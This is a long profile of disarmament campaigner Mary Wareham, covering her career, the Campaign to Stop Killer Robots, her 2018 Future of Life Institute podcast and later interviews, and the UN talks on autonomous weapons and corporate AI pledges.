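# Mary Wareham on the Future of Life Institute podcast and in other interviews

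## Mary Wareham, the campaign and the record of interviews

Mary Wareham is a disarmament campaigner from New Zealand who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, from its founding in 2012 until March 2021. The coalition wants a treaty to ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Such weapons were not in general use when the campaign began, so much of Wareham's work was explaining to diplomats, journalists and podcast listeners why governments should ban weapons that were mostly still to come. Overton wrote in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026) that governments had agreed no binding rules after 13 years of talks at the United Nations.

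### Career

Wareham began her disarmament work with landmines. After a year as a researcher for the New Zealand parliament, she took a job in Washington in 1996 with the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. According to her Human Rights Watch staff biography, *Mary Wareham*, she assisted Jody Williams there in coordinating the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which won its treaty in 1997. In 1998 she joined Human Rights Watch, which investigates and publicises abuses around the world, and set up the Landmine Monitor, a research project that tracks countries' compliance with the treaty. From 2006 to 2008 she was advocacy director of Oxfam New Zealand and worked for the treaty against cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives), which states adopted in 2008. From 2012 she was advocacy director of the Arms Division at Human Rights Watch and ran the killer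 robots campaign in that role.

Some of Wareham's interviewers have wrongly credited her with a share of the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, which went to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and Jody Williams. Collective 20, a group of left-wing writers who spoke to her in 2020, introduced her as a "joint recipient", and the listing for Big Ideas' *From landmines to killer robots*, a podcast of an event in June 2024, describes her as "Co-Laureate (with Jody Williams)". Wareham gave an accurate account to Victoria University of Wellington, her old university, saying that she was in Oslo to "witness" the campaign and her "then boss" receive the honour. The mistake may come from her official biography, which uses "co-laureate" to describe the landmine campaign in a sentence about Wareham, so a hasty reader could think it refers to her.

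Wareham no longer works at Human Rights Watch. She became deputy director of its Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division in 2024, and Common Dreams quoted her as a deputy director there in April 2025. A copy of her Bluesky account, with a latest post dated 10 July 2025, still gives her title as "Arms Director, Human Rights Watch", but a later copy of her staff page, with a 2026 copyright line, lists her as "Former Deputy Director". If the Bluesky title was up to date, she left in the second half of 2025 or during 2026. No public source found so far gives the exact date, her reason for leaving or her next post. Judging by the Human Rights Watch staff page *Verity Coyle*, her successor in charge of arms work is Coyle, who came from Amnesty International and had also worked on the killer robots campaign. Biographies that still place Wareham at Human Rights Watch, such as Just Security's *Mary Wareham*,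 are out of date.

### How the campaign began

In October 2012 Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. According to *Passing the Baton*, an essay Wareham wrote when she stepped down, they agreed to start a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons before they arrived and to establish the principle of human control over the use of force.

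The meeting followed a good deal of preparation. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), Wareham said she spent 2011 and 2012 talking to many of the people whom her colleague Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer, was consulting for Human Rights Watch's first report on these weapons. While Docherty asked them about the weapons, Wareham asked whether they shared the concern and wanted a coalition that could speak to governments with one voice, as the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns had done. The report came out in November 2012, and the campaign launched publicly in April 2013. The philosopher Peter Asaro, another guest on the podcast, had helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, before Human Rights Watch took up the subject, and that group joined the new coalition.

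The arrangement seems to have been provisional at first. One item in *Mary Wareham*, a list by the New Zealand public broadcaster RNZ of its radio pieces on her, describes her as "interim" global coordinator. She held the role for more than eight years, and by the time she stepped down the coalition had 172 member organisations in 62 countries.

Wareham recalled that commentators mocked the campaign's name and thought its goal unrealistic, while officials, including serving officers, asked what had taken it so long. As a founder, she had good reason to remember it that way, though governments did agree to hold talks within about a year of the founding meeting. She stepped down as coordinator in March 2021, when she moved back to New Zealand, and handed over to the campaign's staff. She stayed at Human Rights Watch and continued to speak about autonomous weapons, so some of the later interviews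 took place after she had stopped running the campaign.

### What the campaign wants to ban

A fully autonomous weapon selects targets and attacks them without meaningful human control. Diplomats say "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and campaigners say "killer robots", but Docherty told the Future of Life Institute that all these names refer to the same thing. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls selecting a target and attacking it the "critical functions" of a weapon, and Wareham wants people to keep control of both. The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is, so it would include a crude device that detects human body heat and fires at it, but not a sophisticated aircraft that flies itself and leaves the choice of target to a person.

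A submarine crew detects a ship and decides to sink it before firing a homing torpedo, whose sensors then steer it towards that target. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who appeared on the same podcast, contrasted this with a weapon that its operators send to search a wide area for targets nobody has yet located, and that attacks without radioing back for approval. He knew of few such weapons in 2018. His main example was the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars.

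The campaign asks for a pre-emptive ban, meaning one that states agree before a weapon is in general use. That term describes most of what Wareham wanted to ban, but the Harpy is a slightly awkward exception. In SafeGround's *Stay in Command* (2020), a podcast series from an Australian disarmament group, she said that the ban was about future weapons and not the ones already out there. Yet when she listed for Collective 20 the systems that the campaign was "going after", she included the Harpy and noted that Israel was already selling it abroad. She exempted Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and the American Phalanx system, which defends ships.

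The harder term is "meaningful human control", which Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 coined. Wareham told SafeGround that the campaign chose "control" because it is stronger than "judgement" or "intervention", which suggest a smaller role for the person, and "meaningful" to ensure that the control has substance. An operator who approves whatever appears on a screen, with no time to think and no idea how the machine arrived at it, would not have meaningful control.

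Wareham divided the requirement into three parts. First, the person must understand how the weapon works, what it might target and the environment in which it will operate, and must have time to deliberate. Second, the weapon must be predictable and reliable, send back relevant information, and let someone intervene after it is activated, which engineers call having a human "on the loop". Third, there must be limits on where the weapon operates, for how long, and against what kinds of target.

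These limits on time and area affect how well a commander can predict what a missile will hit, even when its software stays the same. A commander who fires a missile that can search for a tank for one minute within one kilometre has a fair idea of what it will hit. If the missile can search for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres, to use Scharre's figures, the commander has no idea. Neither Scharre nor Wareham claimed to know where between these two cases control stops being meaningful. Scharre, who had tried to write guidance on this at the Pentagon, said the answer would differ between tanks in a city and ships at sea. Wareham said states would have to settle the acceptable level of control by negotiating a treaty.

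Wareham said in 2018 that some states take "meaningful human control" to include good programming, careful design or a legal review before the military adopts the weapon. The definition of a fully autonomous weapon depends on this phrase, so a government that reads it loosely enough could support a ban and give up almost nothing. This makes it difficult to count governments for and against a ban.

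### How the Geneva talks work

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with a general text and separate protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 states added a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any such weapon was in general use. Wareham and Docherty both cite this protocol as the main precedent for a pre-emptive ban. It also shows how narrow such a ban can be, since armed forces kept using lasers for other purposes, such as aiming at equipment.

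The first meetings were informal. States later moved the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which, despite its name, is open to all members of the treaty. More than 80 countries were following it by 2018, and Wareham told podcast listeners that it was not "a dozen guys sitting around the table". About every five years, the members also hold a Review Conference, where they can set new mandates or adopt new protocols. The most recent one was scheduled for 16–20 November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament newsletter.

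The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. A government that opposes a ban can therefore keep saying that a decision would be premature, without having to defend killer robots in public.

Such a government most wants to prevent a negotiating mandate, which is a decision to start writing a law. Until there is a mandate, states exchange views, hear from experts and write reports, but nobody has undertaken to produce a law at the end. The mandate also needs consensus, so the objecting state can block it before there is any treaty for others to sign. States can even discuss a draft without negotiating. In September 2025, after 11 years of meetings and still no negotiations, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiating on the basis of the "rolling text", the expert group's working draft.

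States that lose patience with the usual UN forums can negotiate a treaty outside them. Governments did this for both the landmine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty, which they wrote in their own conferences, and Wareham had worked on both campaigns. She had seen this approach succeed twice before she attended any CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, which partly explains why she treated the Geneva talks as only one possible route to a treaty.

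### The interviews

Wareham put her case to quite different audiences. The main appearances are these:

| Date | Outlet | Audience | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2018 | Future of Life Institute | People who work on or follow AI | Podcast, jointly with Bonnie Docherty; full transcript |
| 2020, after 10 August | Collective 20 | Left-wing activists | Written questions and answers, with editors' notes |
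| 1 September 2020 | SafeGround | Australians with an interest in disarmament | Podcast; full transcript |
| 2021 | Victoria University of Wellington | Former students | Profile with quotations |
| 4 June 2024 | Big Ideas | General listeners | Recording of a Human Rights Watch event in Sydney |
| Various | RNZ | New Zealand radio listeners | Broadcaster's short summaries |

These sources are not equally good evidence. A full transcript has Wareham's whole argument in order, along with the questions that prompted each part, but it can contain errors. SafeGround's transcript, for example, has "Norfolk Grumman" for the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. A broadcaster's summary gives little more than the topic. RNZ's list records that Wareham was "disappointed" by New Zealand's response to killer robots, but not what she thought the government should have done. The quotations in a profile are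 real, but the writer chose them, and the university's writer was more interested in a graduate's career than in arms control.

All three of the long interviews were also friendly. Ariel Conn, who hosted the Future of Life Institute's podcast, said in the episode that she supported a ban. John Rodsted of SafeGround called the weapons "horrendous", and Collective 20 added notes in which its members condemned them. None of the interviewers was trying to catch Wareham out, so where she leaves an objection unanswered, that may be because no one raised it.

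The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, especially AI. Its listeners were the people with the skills needed to build autonomous weapons, and the episode's written introduction invited those who work with AI to sign a pledge not to help build any. A few other people probably heard it too, because a community radio contributor in Bristol reposted the programme two days later as BCfm's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Wareham and Docherty shared about 29 minutes of the programme. They divided the questions, with Docherty taking much of the law, and it is easy to credit one of them with the other's argument. For instance, when Conn asked why they wanted a ban and not some lesser measure, Docherty answered first and at length.

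This is Wareham's only known appearance on the institute's podcast. She is not on the April 2019 episode, *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons?*, though its title might suggest she would be. The guests were Docherty, the physician Emilia Javorsky, Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International.

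## The July 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast

### The pledge and the episode

The Future of Life Institute released the episode less than two weeks after launching a pledge by AI companies and researchers not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at a large AI conference in Stockholm. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had already signed, according to the press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The signatories included Google DeepMind and its chief executive Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. By the time Conn recorded the podcast, more than 220 companies and organisations and 2,800 individuals had signed.

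In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), signatories promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else in doing so. They agreed that nobody should let a machine decide to take a human life, and they feared an arms race that governments had no means of managing. States were due to meet in Geneva at the end of August, and the organisers hoped the pledge would push lawmakers towards an international agreement.

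When talking to Wareham and Docherty, Conn spoke of the ban as a shared project, "what we're trying to do". Scharre, the guest with the most doubts about a ban, appeared first in the programme. Wareham and Docherty appeared fourth and answered only the parts of his argument that Conn passed on to them.

### Two ways of putting the demand

After Docherty explained why the campaign wanted a ban, Wareham told the Future of Life Institute that the demand could be framed negatively, as a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, or positively, as keeping meaningful human control over weapons systems and the use of force.

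Wareham saw governments converging on both a ban and the need for human control, but her figures show much more agreement on human control. Twenty-six countries supported a ban, while virtually all of the 85 that had spoken on the subject accepted the need for "some form of human control".

The two demands are equivalent only if "meaningful human control" has a fixed meaning and every weapon without it is banned. The positive demand got further in Geneva. By December 2025 delegates had provisionally agreed on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The prohibitions in the same draft mostly restate the existing law of war. For example, they forbid using an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as that law already requires.

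### The moral line

When Conn asked what worried her about weapons without human control, Wareham left the legal problems to Docherty and began with morality. She said it was abhorrent to let a machine take human life "on the battlefield or in policing or in border control". She said the Nobel peace laureates and religious leaders in the campaign saw it as a step too far. She also asked where the ethics was in "outsourcing killing to machines".

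This is more an assertion of a moral line than an argument for one. A listener who didn't share the reaction would want to know why dying by a machine's decision is worse than dying by a soldier's. Docherty's answer was that people bring judgement to the use of force. A commander who weighs an attack's military gain against the harm to civilians makes a partly ethical choice, and Docherty did not think anyone could program that judgement into a robot.

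Asaro, the philosopher on the programme, argued that killing is normally wrong, so whoever kills needs a reason that justifies it. A machine applies rules without having reasons, so he considered a death that results from its decision arbitrary, even if a soldier would have chosen the same target. He thought such a death violates human dignity, which he understood as a relation between people who owe each other reasons. Improvements in accuracy would weaken his argument less than Docherty's, though he conceded that machines might one day understand what it means to take a life.

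By mentioning policing and border control, Wareham extends the case beyond war. The Geneva draft relies on the law of armed conflict, which does not govern ordinary police work. A ban on development and production would still affect the police indirectly, because there would be no such weapons for them to buy.

The International Committee of the Red Cross raised the same worry in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wrote that if states develop autonomous weapons that target people, police and other security forces may end up using them, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort. It asked states to prohibit the development and use of such weapons.

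### Instability and misuse

Wareham then asked, without offering answers, how these weapons would affect regional stability and how dictators, one-party states, military regimes and armed groups would use them. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who spoke before her, had explained how they might cause instability. He expected the weapons to be cheap, so that North Korea, for example, could get them far more easily than it got nuclear weapons. He also said that a country under attack might be unable to tell who was responsible, because there would be no radio signal to trace back to a base.

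Dictators now depend on soldiers, who can mutiny or refuse an order to fire on civilians. Autonomous weapons would free an abusive leader from the fear of such resistance, according to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper that set out much of the argument Docherty used on the podcast.

But a ban is also harder to enforce when the weapons are cheap. Scharre said that agreements are easier to reach when only a couple of countries have a technology than when it is widely available. An armed group that can assemble its own weapons has little reason to care what states have signed. Docherty answered this kind of objection by saying that weapons in national arsenals inevitably reach people who will misuse them, and that a ban creates a stigma that influences even countries outside the treaty. That answers the worry about theft or sale from government stocks fairly well,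 but it is less effective as an answer about groups that build their own weapons.

### Military powers and other states

Wareham thought the talks had opened "a little bit" of a North-South divide between the military powers with money to invest in increasingly autonomous weapons and the vast majority of countries. In her account, the majority asked what the point of it all was and whether the United Nations had forgotten its goal of disarmament.

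The list of governments behind a ban fits this description quite well. The pledge's web page names 30, and only Austria and the Holy See are in Europe. Most of the others are in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. But the list also includes China and Pakistan, which both have considerable military ambitions. China had also limited its support to a ban on use.

The divide remained in 2026. After the March meeting in Geneva, Varella (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft, including a group of African states that had just joined. ThePrint reported that month that Russia and the United States were among those opposed to new binding rules.

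Wareham saw the numbers as a sign of strength, but few of the countries most eager for a ban are building the weapons. Scharre pointed out that great powers, worried about their own security, had driven most past attempts to ban weapons. Campaigners had succeeded with landmines and cluster munitions because those weapons were maiming and killing people every day. He doubted that the same public pressure would build against a weapon that still sounded like science fiction.

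Conn asked the two campaigners what role great powers and civil society would each play. Docherty said a treaty could have both humanitarian and security motives, and gave chemical weapons as an example of security motives. Wareham said it was rare to hear governments debate the ethics of a weapon before they had to deal with its consequences, and she saw the debate as an opportunity. Scharre saw the lack of victims as the main weakness of the campaign's method, and Wareham did not explain how to make up for it.

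### A case for people who work on AI

Wareham said that armed forces were going to use AI and autonomy, and that the campaign wanted to "draw a normative line" within that use. An engineer could therefore support the ban and still accept an army's use of AI in logistics or mine clearance, two of the uses Walsh welcomed.

The underlying technology has many uses. According to Walsh, much the same algorithms would let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians and let a drone track and kill combatants. Banning the algorithms would be absurd, and the campaign never proposed it. In its 2015 paper, Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit research only if its results could be used solely for fully autonomous weapons, or if the researchers explicitly intended them for such weapons.

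Wareham also excluded cyber operations. The campaign was about "kinetic weapons", which she described as "actual things that can kill people physically". Software that attacks computer networks without supervision would fall outside the ban, however much damage it did.

The remaining question was where to draw the line between a machine that assists and one that selects a target and fires on it. Wareham drew it at the use of force, "lethal or otherwise", which is broader than the pledge. Conn had written in the press release that the pledge concerned machines that kill people, not systems that only defend against other weapons. Wareham's wording would include an autonomous weapon that only injures, or one that attacks empty vehicles. Someone could therefore sign the pledge in good faith without wanting everything the campaign wanted. Scharre had noticed this problem in the wider debate, where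 he often couldn't tell whether people objected to weapons that target humans or to weapons that target anything.

She valued the pledge mainly for its effect on governments. She said that the signatories were not going to wait for regulation, and that their promise showed states what they expected states to do as well. She mentioned Google's new principles against AI for weapons as a similar commitment.

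This kind of pressure depends on the signatories keeping their word, and by 2026 there was reason to doubt some of them. Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind that June over Google's new contract with the Pentagon. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he argued that the contract appeared to break the pledge that DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean had signed. Dean later left Google too, but Turner noted in his longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), that no public information connected Dean's departure with the contract.

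Turner wrote that the contract had no restrictions against killer robots, which may be too strong. The contract bars the use of AI for autonomous weapons "without human oversight", according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, but gives Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions. Whether the contract breaks the pledge therefore depends on how much oversight the Pentagon thinks is enough.

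Musk's case is also unclear. His companies SpaceX and xAI entered a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that later phases include finding and engaging targets. If a person approves each target, the swarm would not meet the pledge's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

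Employees have also lost some of their influence. In 2018, staff protests led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Protests did not stop the 2026 contract, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the staff's leverage now appeared limited. Turner concluded that society needed binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Wareham had wanted the pledge to lead to law from the start. Its weakness supports her view that a treaty is necessary, but also leaves her with less pressure to get one.

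### Docherty's arguments and the precedent of blinding lasers

Docherty made most of the case against lesser measures. She said that people who favour regulation assume users will follow all the rules, and in her experience users don't. She answered those who would rather wait and see how the technology develops with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction where there is a significant risk of public harm. The principle is less decisive if the weapons might also prevent harm. Scharre described a camp that expected the weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers and so spare civilians, and anyone in that camp would say that a ban would also harm civilians.

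Docherty said that states had worried about cruelty, an arms race and the effect on peaceful technology when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, and that the ban had worked without impeding civilian lasers. Blinding lasers also raised concerns about proliferation that closely resemble those about autonomous weapons. The Red Cross told delegates in 1995 that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. It had also reported that rich countries could expect to keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, and Human Rights Watch believes this helped persuade those countries' armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had it.

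The law professor Rebecca Crootof disputed the comparison soon after the paper came out. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) listed twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Only one of them, an active civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. In 1995, states knew exactly what they were giving up, and they gave up little because they could still use lasers to dazzle enemy troops temporarily or kill them. Autonomous weapons are a broad class with great military value, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether a given weapon was choosing its own targets.

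Crootof's objection is about whether states will agree to a ban, and it does not address Docherty's reasons for wanting one. Crootof seems to have the stronger argument about whether states will agree. Human Rights Watch accepted that autonomous weapons could change warfare far more than lasers would have, and argued that this made a ban more urgent. This potential effect may well make a ban more urgent, but it also gives armed forces more reason to refuse one. The protocol is narrower than the campaign's demand in another way. By Crootof's account, it forbids states to use or transfer the lasers, whereas Wareham wanted to ban development and production too.

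Wareham added a precedent that she credited to another of Docherty's papers. Governments had banned chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines largely because nobody could control their effects after deploying them. This fits her case better than the laser precedent because it directly concerns control, though it doesn't establish how much control a commander must have.

### Where control ends

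At the Pentagon, Scharre had found it easy to say that people should choose the targets, but hard to tell an engineer how long a weapon should therefore be allowed to loiter or how large an area its sensor should be allowed to cover.

He compared the missile that searches one kilometre for one minute to a police dog sent after a suspect, and the one that searches 1,000 kilometres for eight hours to a mad dog roaming the streets. He thought the time limit, whether one, two, ten or twenty minutes, would vary with the target and the surroundings.

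The US Navy once owned a weapon that fell between the two. In the 1980s a patrol aircraft could spot a Soviet ship and radio its position to a destroyer, which would fire a Tomahawk anti-ship missile. The ship would have moved by the time the missile arrived, so the missile flew a search pattern and attacked the ship it found, which might have been the wrong one. This made it unclear whether the crew or the missile had selected the target. Scharre called it an autonomous weapon because of the uncertainty about what it would hit. The Navy never used it, and he believed officers did not trust it.

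The Tomahawk example is a problem for Wareham's line. She wanted people to keep control of selecting targets, but the Tomahawk's crew had selected a target and still could not be sure what the missile would attack. Scharre also said that successful bans tend to be simple and clear. A limit that changes with the terrain and the target may be the right way to preserve control, but it would make a treaty complicated.

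Conn did not ask Wareham about the example. Wareham came closest to it when she complained that some states stretch "meaningful human control" to cover good programming or legal review, when the crux was selecting targets and firing on them. Her complaint addresses states that weaken the phrase by counting human decisions made in the laboratory or the procurement office, but not Scharre's case, in which a commander makes a decision on the battlefield and the weapon then carries it too far.

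Moyes addressed this by pointing out that armed forces already use weapons that recognise the heat shape of an armoured vehicle and strike it. He thought people accept this because the weapon covers a fairly small area soon after a commander launches it. As the area and time grow, the commander's ability to foresee the consequences shrinks until it means little.

Moyes also had a legal reason for the limits. The law of war requires a commander to make certain judgements about each attack. One attack may involve several strikes, but if a single launch can lead to strikes across a region over many hours, the commander has made one judgement where the law requires many. Heather Roff and Moyes (2016) had already written a briefing paper on the idea for the Geneva delegates, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

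Moyes gave no number of minutes or kilometres either. His test was whether a commander understands the place and period in which the weapon may strike well enough to judge what it is likely to do. Two honest commanders might answer differently, and a dishonest one could always say yes. Still, the test explains why the one-minute missile is acceptable and the eight-hour weapon is not, which the phrase "selecting targets" alone cannot do.

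The Geneva draft largely follows Moyes. The December 2025 version says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself, but it gives no figures. The GGE on LAWS also listed legal reviews separately from these limits, much as Wareham would have wanted. However, the draft calls for human control "across the lifecycle" of a weapon, and a government could still cite those words to count good programming as human control.

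By August 2026 a later version had kept the detailed measures on human control but dropped a restriction to military objects. The ICRC wanted a stricter version of that restriction, limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus used to carry soldiers, by contrast, may be carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. The Review Conference in November ended without launching treaty negotiations, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, so none of these limits is binding yet.

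## Interviews with campaigners, radio and newspapers

### Three components of control

After appearing with Docherty on the 2018 podcast, Wareham gave two long interviews alone in 2020. For SafeGround's *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020), John Rodsted asked her about subjects as varied as hacking and universities, while Collective 20 asked more about politics and particular weapons.

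Wareham told SafeGround that the campaign usually talks about autonomy because people still don't agree on what artificial intelligence is. She divided meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational components, as the campaign had done in a paper published a few months earlier.

Suppose, for example, that an army buys a drone that circles over an area, recognises artillery guns by their shape and heat, and dives into one. The decision-making component concerns the officer who launches it. The officer must know that the software sometimes mistakes a crane for a gun and whether farmers are working nearby, and must have time to think about both. The technological component concerns the drone itself, which must work in battle as it did in trials, send back a picture of its target and break off its attack when ordered. The operational component concerns the mission,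 which the officer might restrict to four square kilometres, twenty minutes and guns well away from houses.

If the enemy jams the radio, the officer can no longer see the picture or call off the dive. Control then depends on what the officer knew before the launch and on the limits of the mission. Wareham did not say whether strict limits could make up for the lost link. A treaty could require the drone to abandon its attack when it loses contact, but armed forces would dislike that. Topol (2016) reported in *How To Save Mankind From A New Breed Of Killer Robots*, a BuzzFeed profile of Wareham, that armed forces want autonomous targeting partly because it works where an enemy can jam communications.

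### Which weapons the ban would cover

When Collective 20 asked how close countries were to fielding such weapons, Wareham replied that they were "on the borderline" and gave examples. She wanted to cover Israel's Harpy and its successor, the Harop, as well as the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea. She also named a long-range anti-ship missile from the American company Lockheed Martin, Britain's experimental Taranis combat aircraft, and the drone swarms that China and the United States were investing in. She exempted Iron Dome and Phalanx.

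This list has no obvious principle behind it. Campaign members told Topol that they had no problem with defensive weapons but objected to offensive ones, partly because offensive ones may target people. But Wareham wanted to cover the SGR-A1, which is stationary and guards a border, as well as the Harpy and the anti-ship missile, which attack equipment. The simplest rule that fits her examples would exempt weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, but she did not state such a rule.

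South Korea says that an operator decides whether the sentry gun fires, but Topol found many reports that the gun also has an automatic mode. An inspector could not tell from the outside whether a person was in control.

Wareham wanted the principle of human control to apply to everyone from the biggest military power to a small armed group. She told SafeGround that if such a group uses an infrared sensor to set off a bomb when someone walks past, it has made an anti-personnel landmine. She thought the 1997 treaty had already dealt with this "dumb end" of the problem.

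### Escalation and the arms race

Rodsted asked what failure would look like. Wareham gave a warning that she credited to roboticists who had approached the campaign in its early days. Two fully autonomous weapons, designed and programmed separately by opposing sides, could meet and start reacting to each other, and the exchange could escalate without anyone being able to rein it in. She compared this to stock market crashes caused by interacting algorithms.

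In a crash of that kind, one program sells, the price falls, and the lower price makes another program sell too. Weapons could behave similarly if each mistook the other's response for a new attack. Both could be working as designed, and neither army could find the problem by testing its own weapon, because it would not have the enemy's software. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist in the campaign, made a similar point to Topol, using the example of American and Chinese swarms moving at supersonic speed.

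Wareham had no example of two weapons doing this, so the argument depends on the analogy. The analogy seems good and, if anything, understates the danger, since an exchange can halt trading for everybody but no one can halt two armies at war. The warning also applies to accurate weapons, unlike many of the campaign's other objections. A supervisor who could switch the weapon off would help only if the interaction was slow enough for a person to follow.

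Wareham heard the arms-race argument from think tanks and defence contractors in Washington, who said that the United States is responsible and China is not, so America must invest in these weapons if China does. She called this a self-perpetuating circle in which Russia was also taking part. She said developing countries rejected the argument because they foresaw the instability an arms race would cause and expected to be the victims. She also said that a German industry association, whose members include large arms manufacturers, had told her it wanted a preventive treaty because it had concluded that the long-term consequences outweighed any short-term benefit.

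This reply explains why everyone might be better off without the race, but not why Washington should trust Beijing to stop. Wareham told SafeGround that the objection that nobody could verify a ban was one of many reasons people give for doing nothing, and that she was more interested in working with those who were taking action. That is a reasonable way to run a coalition, but a defence ministry would still want to know how a ban could be verified.

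She had a better reply to governments that deny having plans for such weapons. She asked why, in that case, they objected to a pre-emptive ban. A government could answer that it wants to keep the option in case a rival builds them first, but it would then be admitting that it might want the weapons.

### Landmines and the burden of proof

Landmines had maimed or killed hundreds of thousands of people before governments banned them. Wareham told Collective 20 that she still felt guilty about this. She also said that when the suffering she documented in her other work got her down, her work on killer robots gave her some hope, because it was a chance to act before the weapons did similar harm.

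People often told Wareham that landmines had been the easy case. According to a September 2024 profile by the Australian broadcaster ABC, she replied that a landmine ban had seemed insurmountable too, because more than 100 countries had used landmines and more than 50 had produced them, with millions in stockpiles. Her reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the landmine treaty was inevitable. It is weaker as a forecast that autonomous weapons will also be banned, because landmines were a cheap weapon that armies already understood, while many armies expect autonomy to transform warfare.

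Wareham also told Collective 20 that the burden of proof lay with the states developing the weapons. They would have to explain how human control works in a particular system and argue for exempting it from the prohibition, as she said states had done in past treaties. In the invented example, the army would have to show how its officer controls the drone, and the ban would apply if it failed to convince the other states. The rule makes sense once governments have agreed to write a ban, but it has little force until then, because a single state can block a decision in Geneva without proving anything.

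### Google and technology workers

Wareham first wrote to Google's leaders about Project Maven in March 2018, a few months before the Future of Life Institute's podcast. In the letter, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) published, she warned that identifying objects in the drone footage could "quickly blur" into identifying targets for lethal force.

Wareham reminded Google that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called on countries to "demilitarize AI" that January, and that Google DeepMind had told a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. She asked Google to support such a treaty publicly and to promise not to work on the weapons.

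According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban*, Google replied in April that its software flagged images for people to review and was intended to save lives and spare analysts tedious work. This reply addressed Google's part in the project, whereas Wareham's question was what the Pentagon might do with the objects the software found.

About 4,000 Google employees also signed a letter against the project, and a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It also said it would keep working with armed forces in other ways. Google staff sent Wareham the principles and thanked her for her input, which is only slight evidence that her letter mattered alongside the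 staff protest.

In 2020 Wareham told SafeGround that the campaign was holding Google to its promise. She admitted that other companies had taken on the Maven work, but said they had faced the same controversy and some of their employees had quit.

Google dropped the promise in February 2025. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post in which Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development (Fortune, 2025). Hassabis had signed a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons and the 2018 pledge. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google replaced the ban with a promise of "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

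The new wording is close to the Pentagon's own. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Topol pointed out that the United States had never defined "appropriate". Google (2026) said in February that the revised principles continued to guide its work. Its Pentagon contract of that year has a loose condition about human oversight and seems compatible with the principles.

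Wareham was also worried about universities. She told SafeGround that the arms race in AI was more of a "talent quest", in which armed forces and arms manufacturers funded research centres and recruited on campus. Engineering and robotics students had written to her because they were uneasy about their universities' ties to the Pentagon. She said she had never really believed in a "military industrial academic complex" until she worked on this issue.

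She did not ask these students to refuse all military work, and said the campaign did not oppose armed forces using AI. But she was suspicious when the Pentagon cited disaster relief to attract technology companies, and asked why the Department of Defense was leading the effort if that was its purpose. She was sceptical even about using robots to clear mines, which Toby Walsh had welcomed on the 2018 podcast, because she thought only a human deminer could clear land completely. She told Collective 20 that much of what the government wanted from technology workers could end up in weapons. An engineer therefore has to guess how a customer will use a general-purpose tool, which is difficult.

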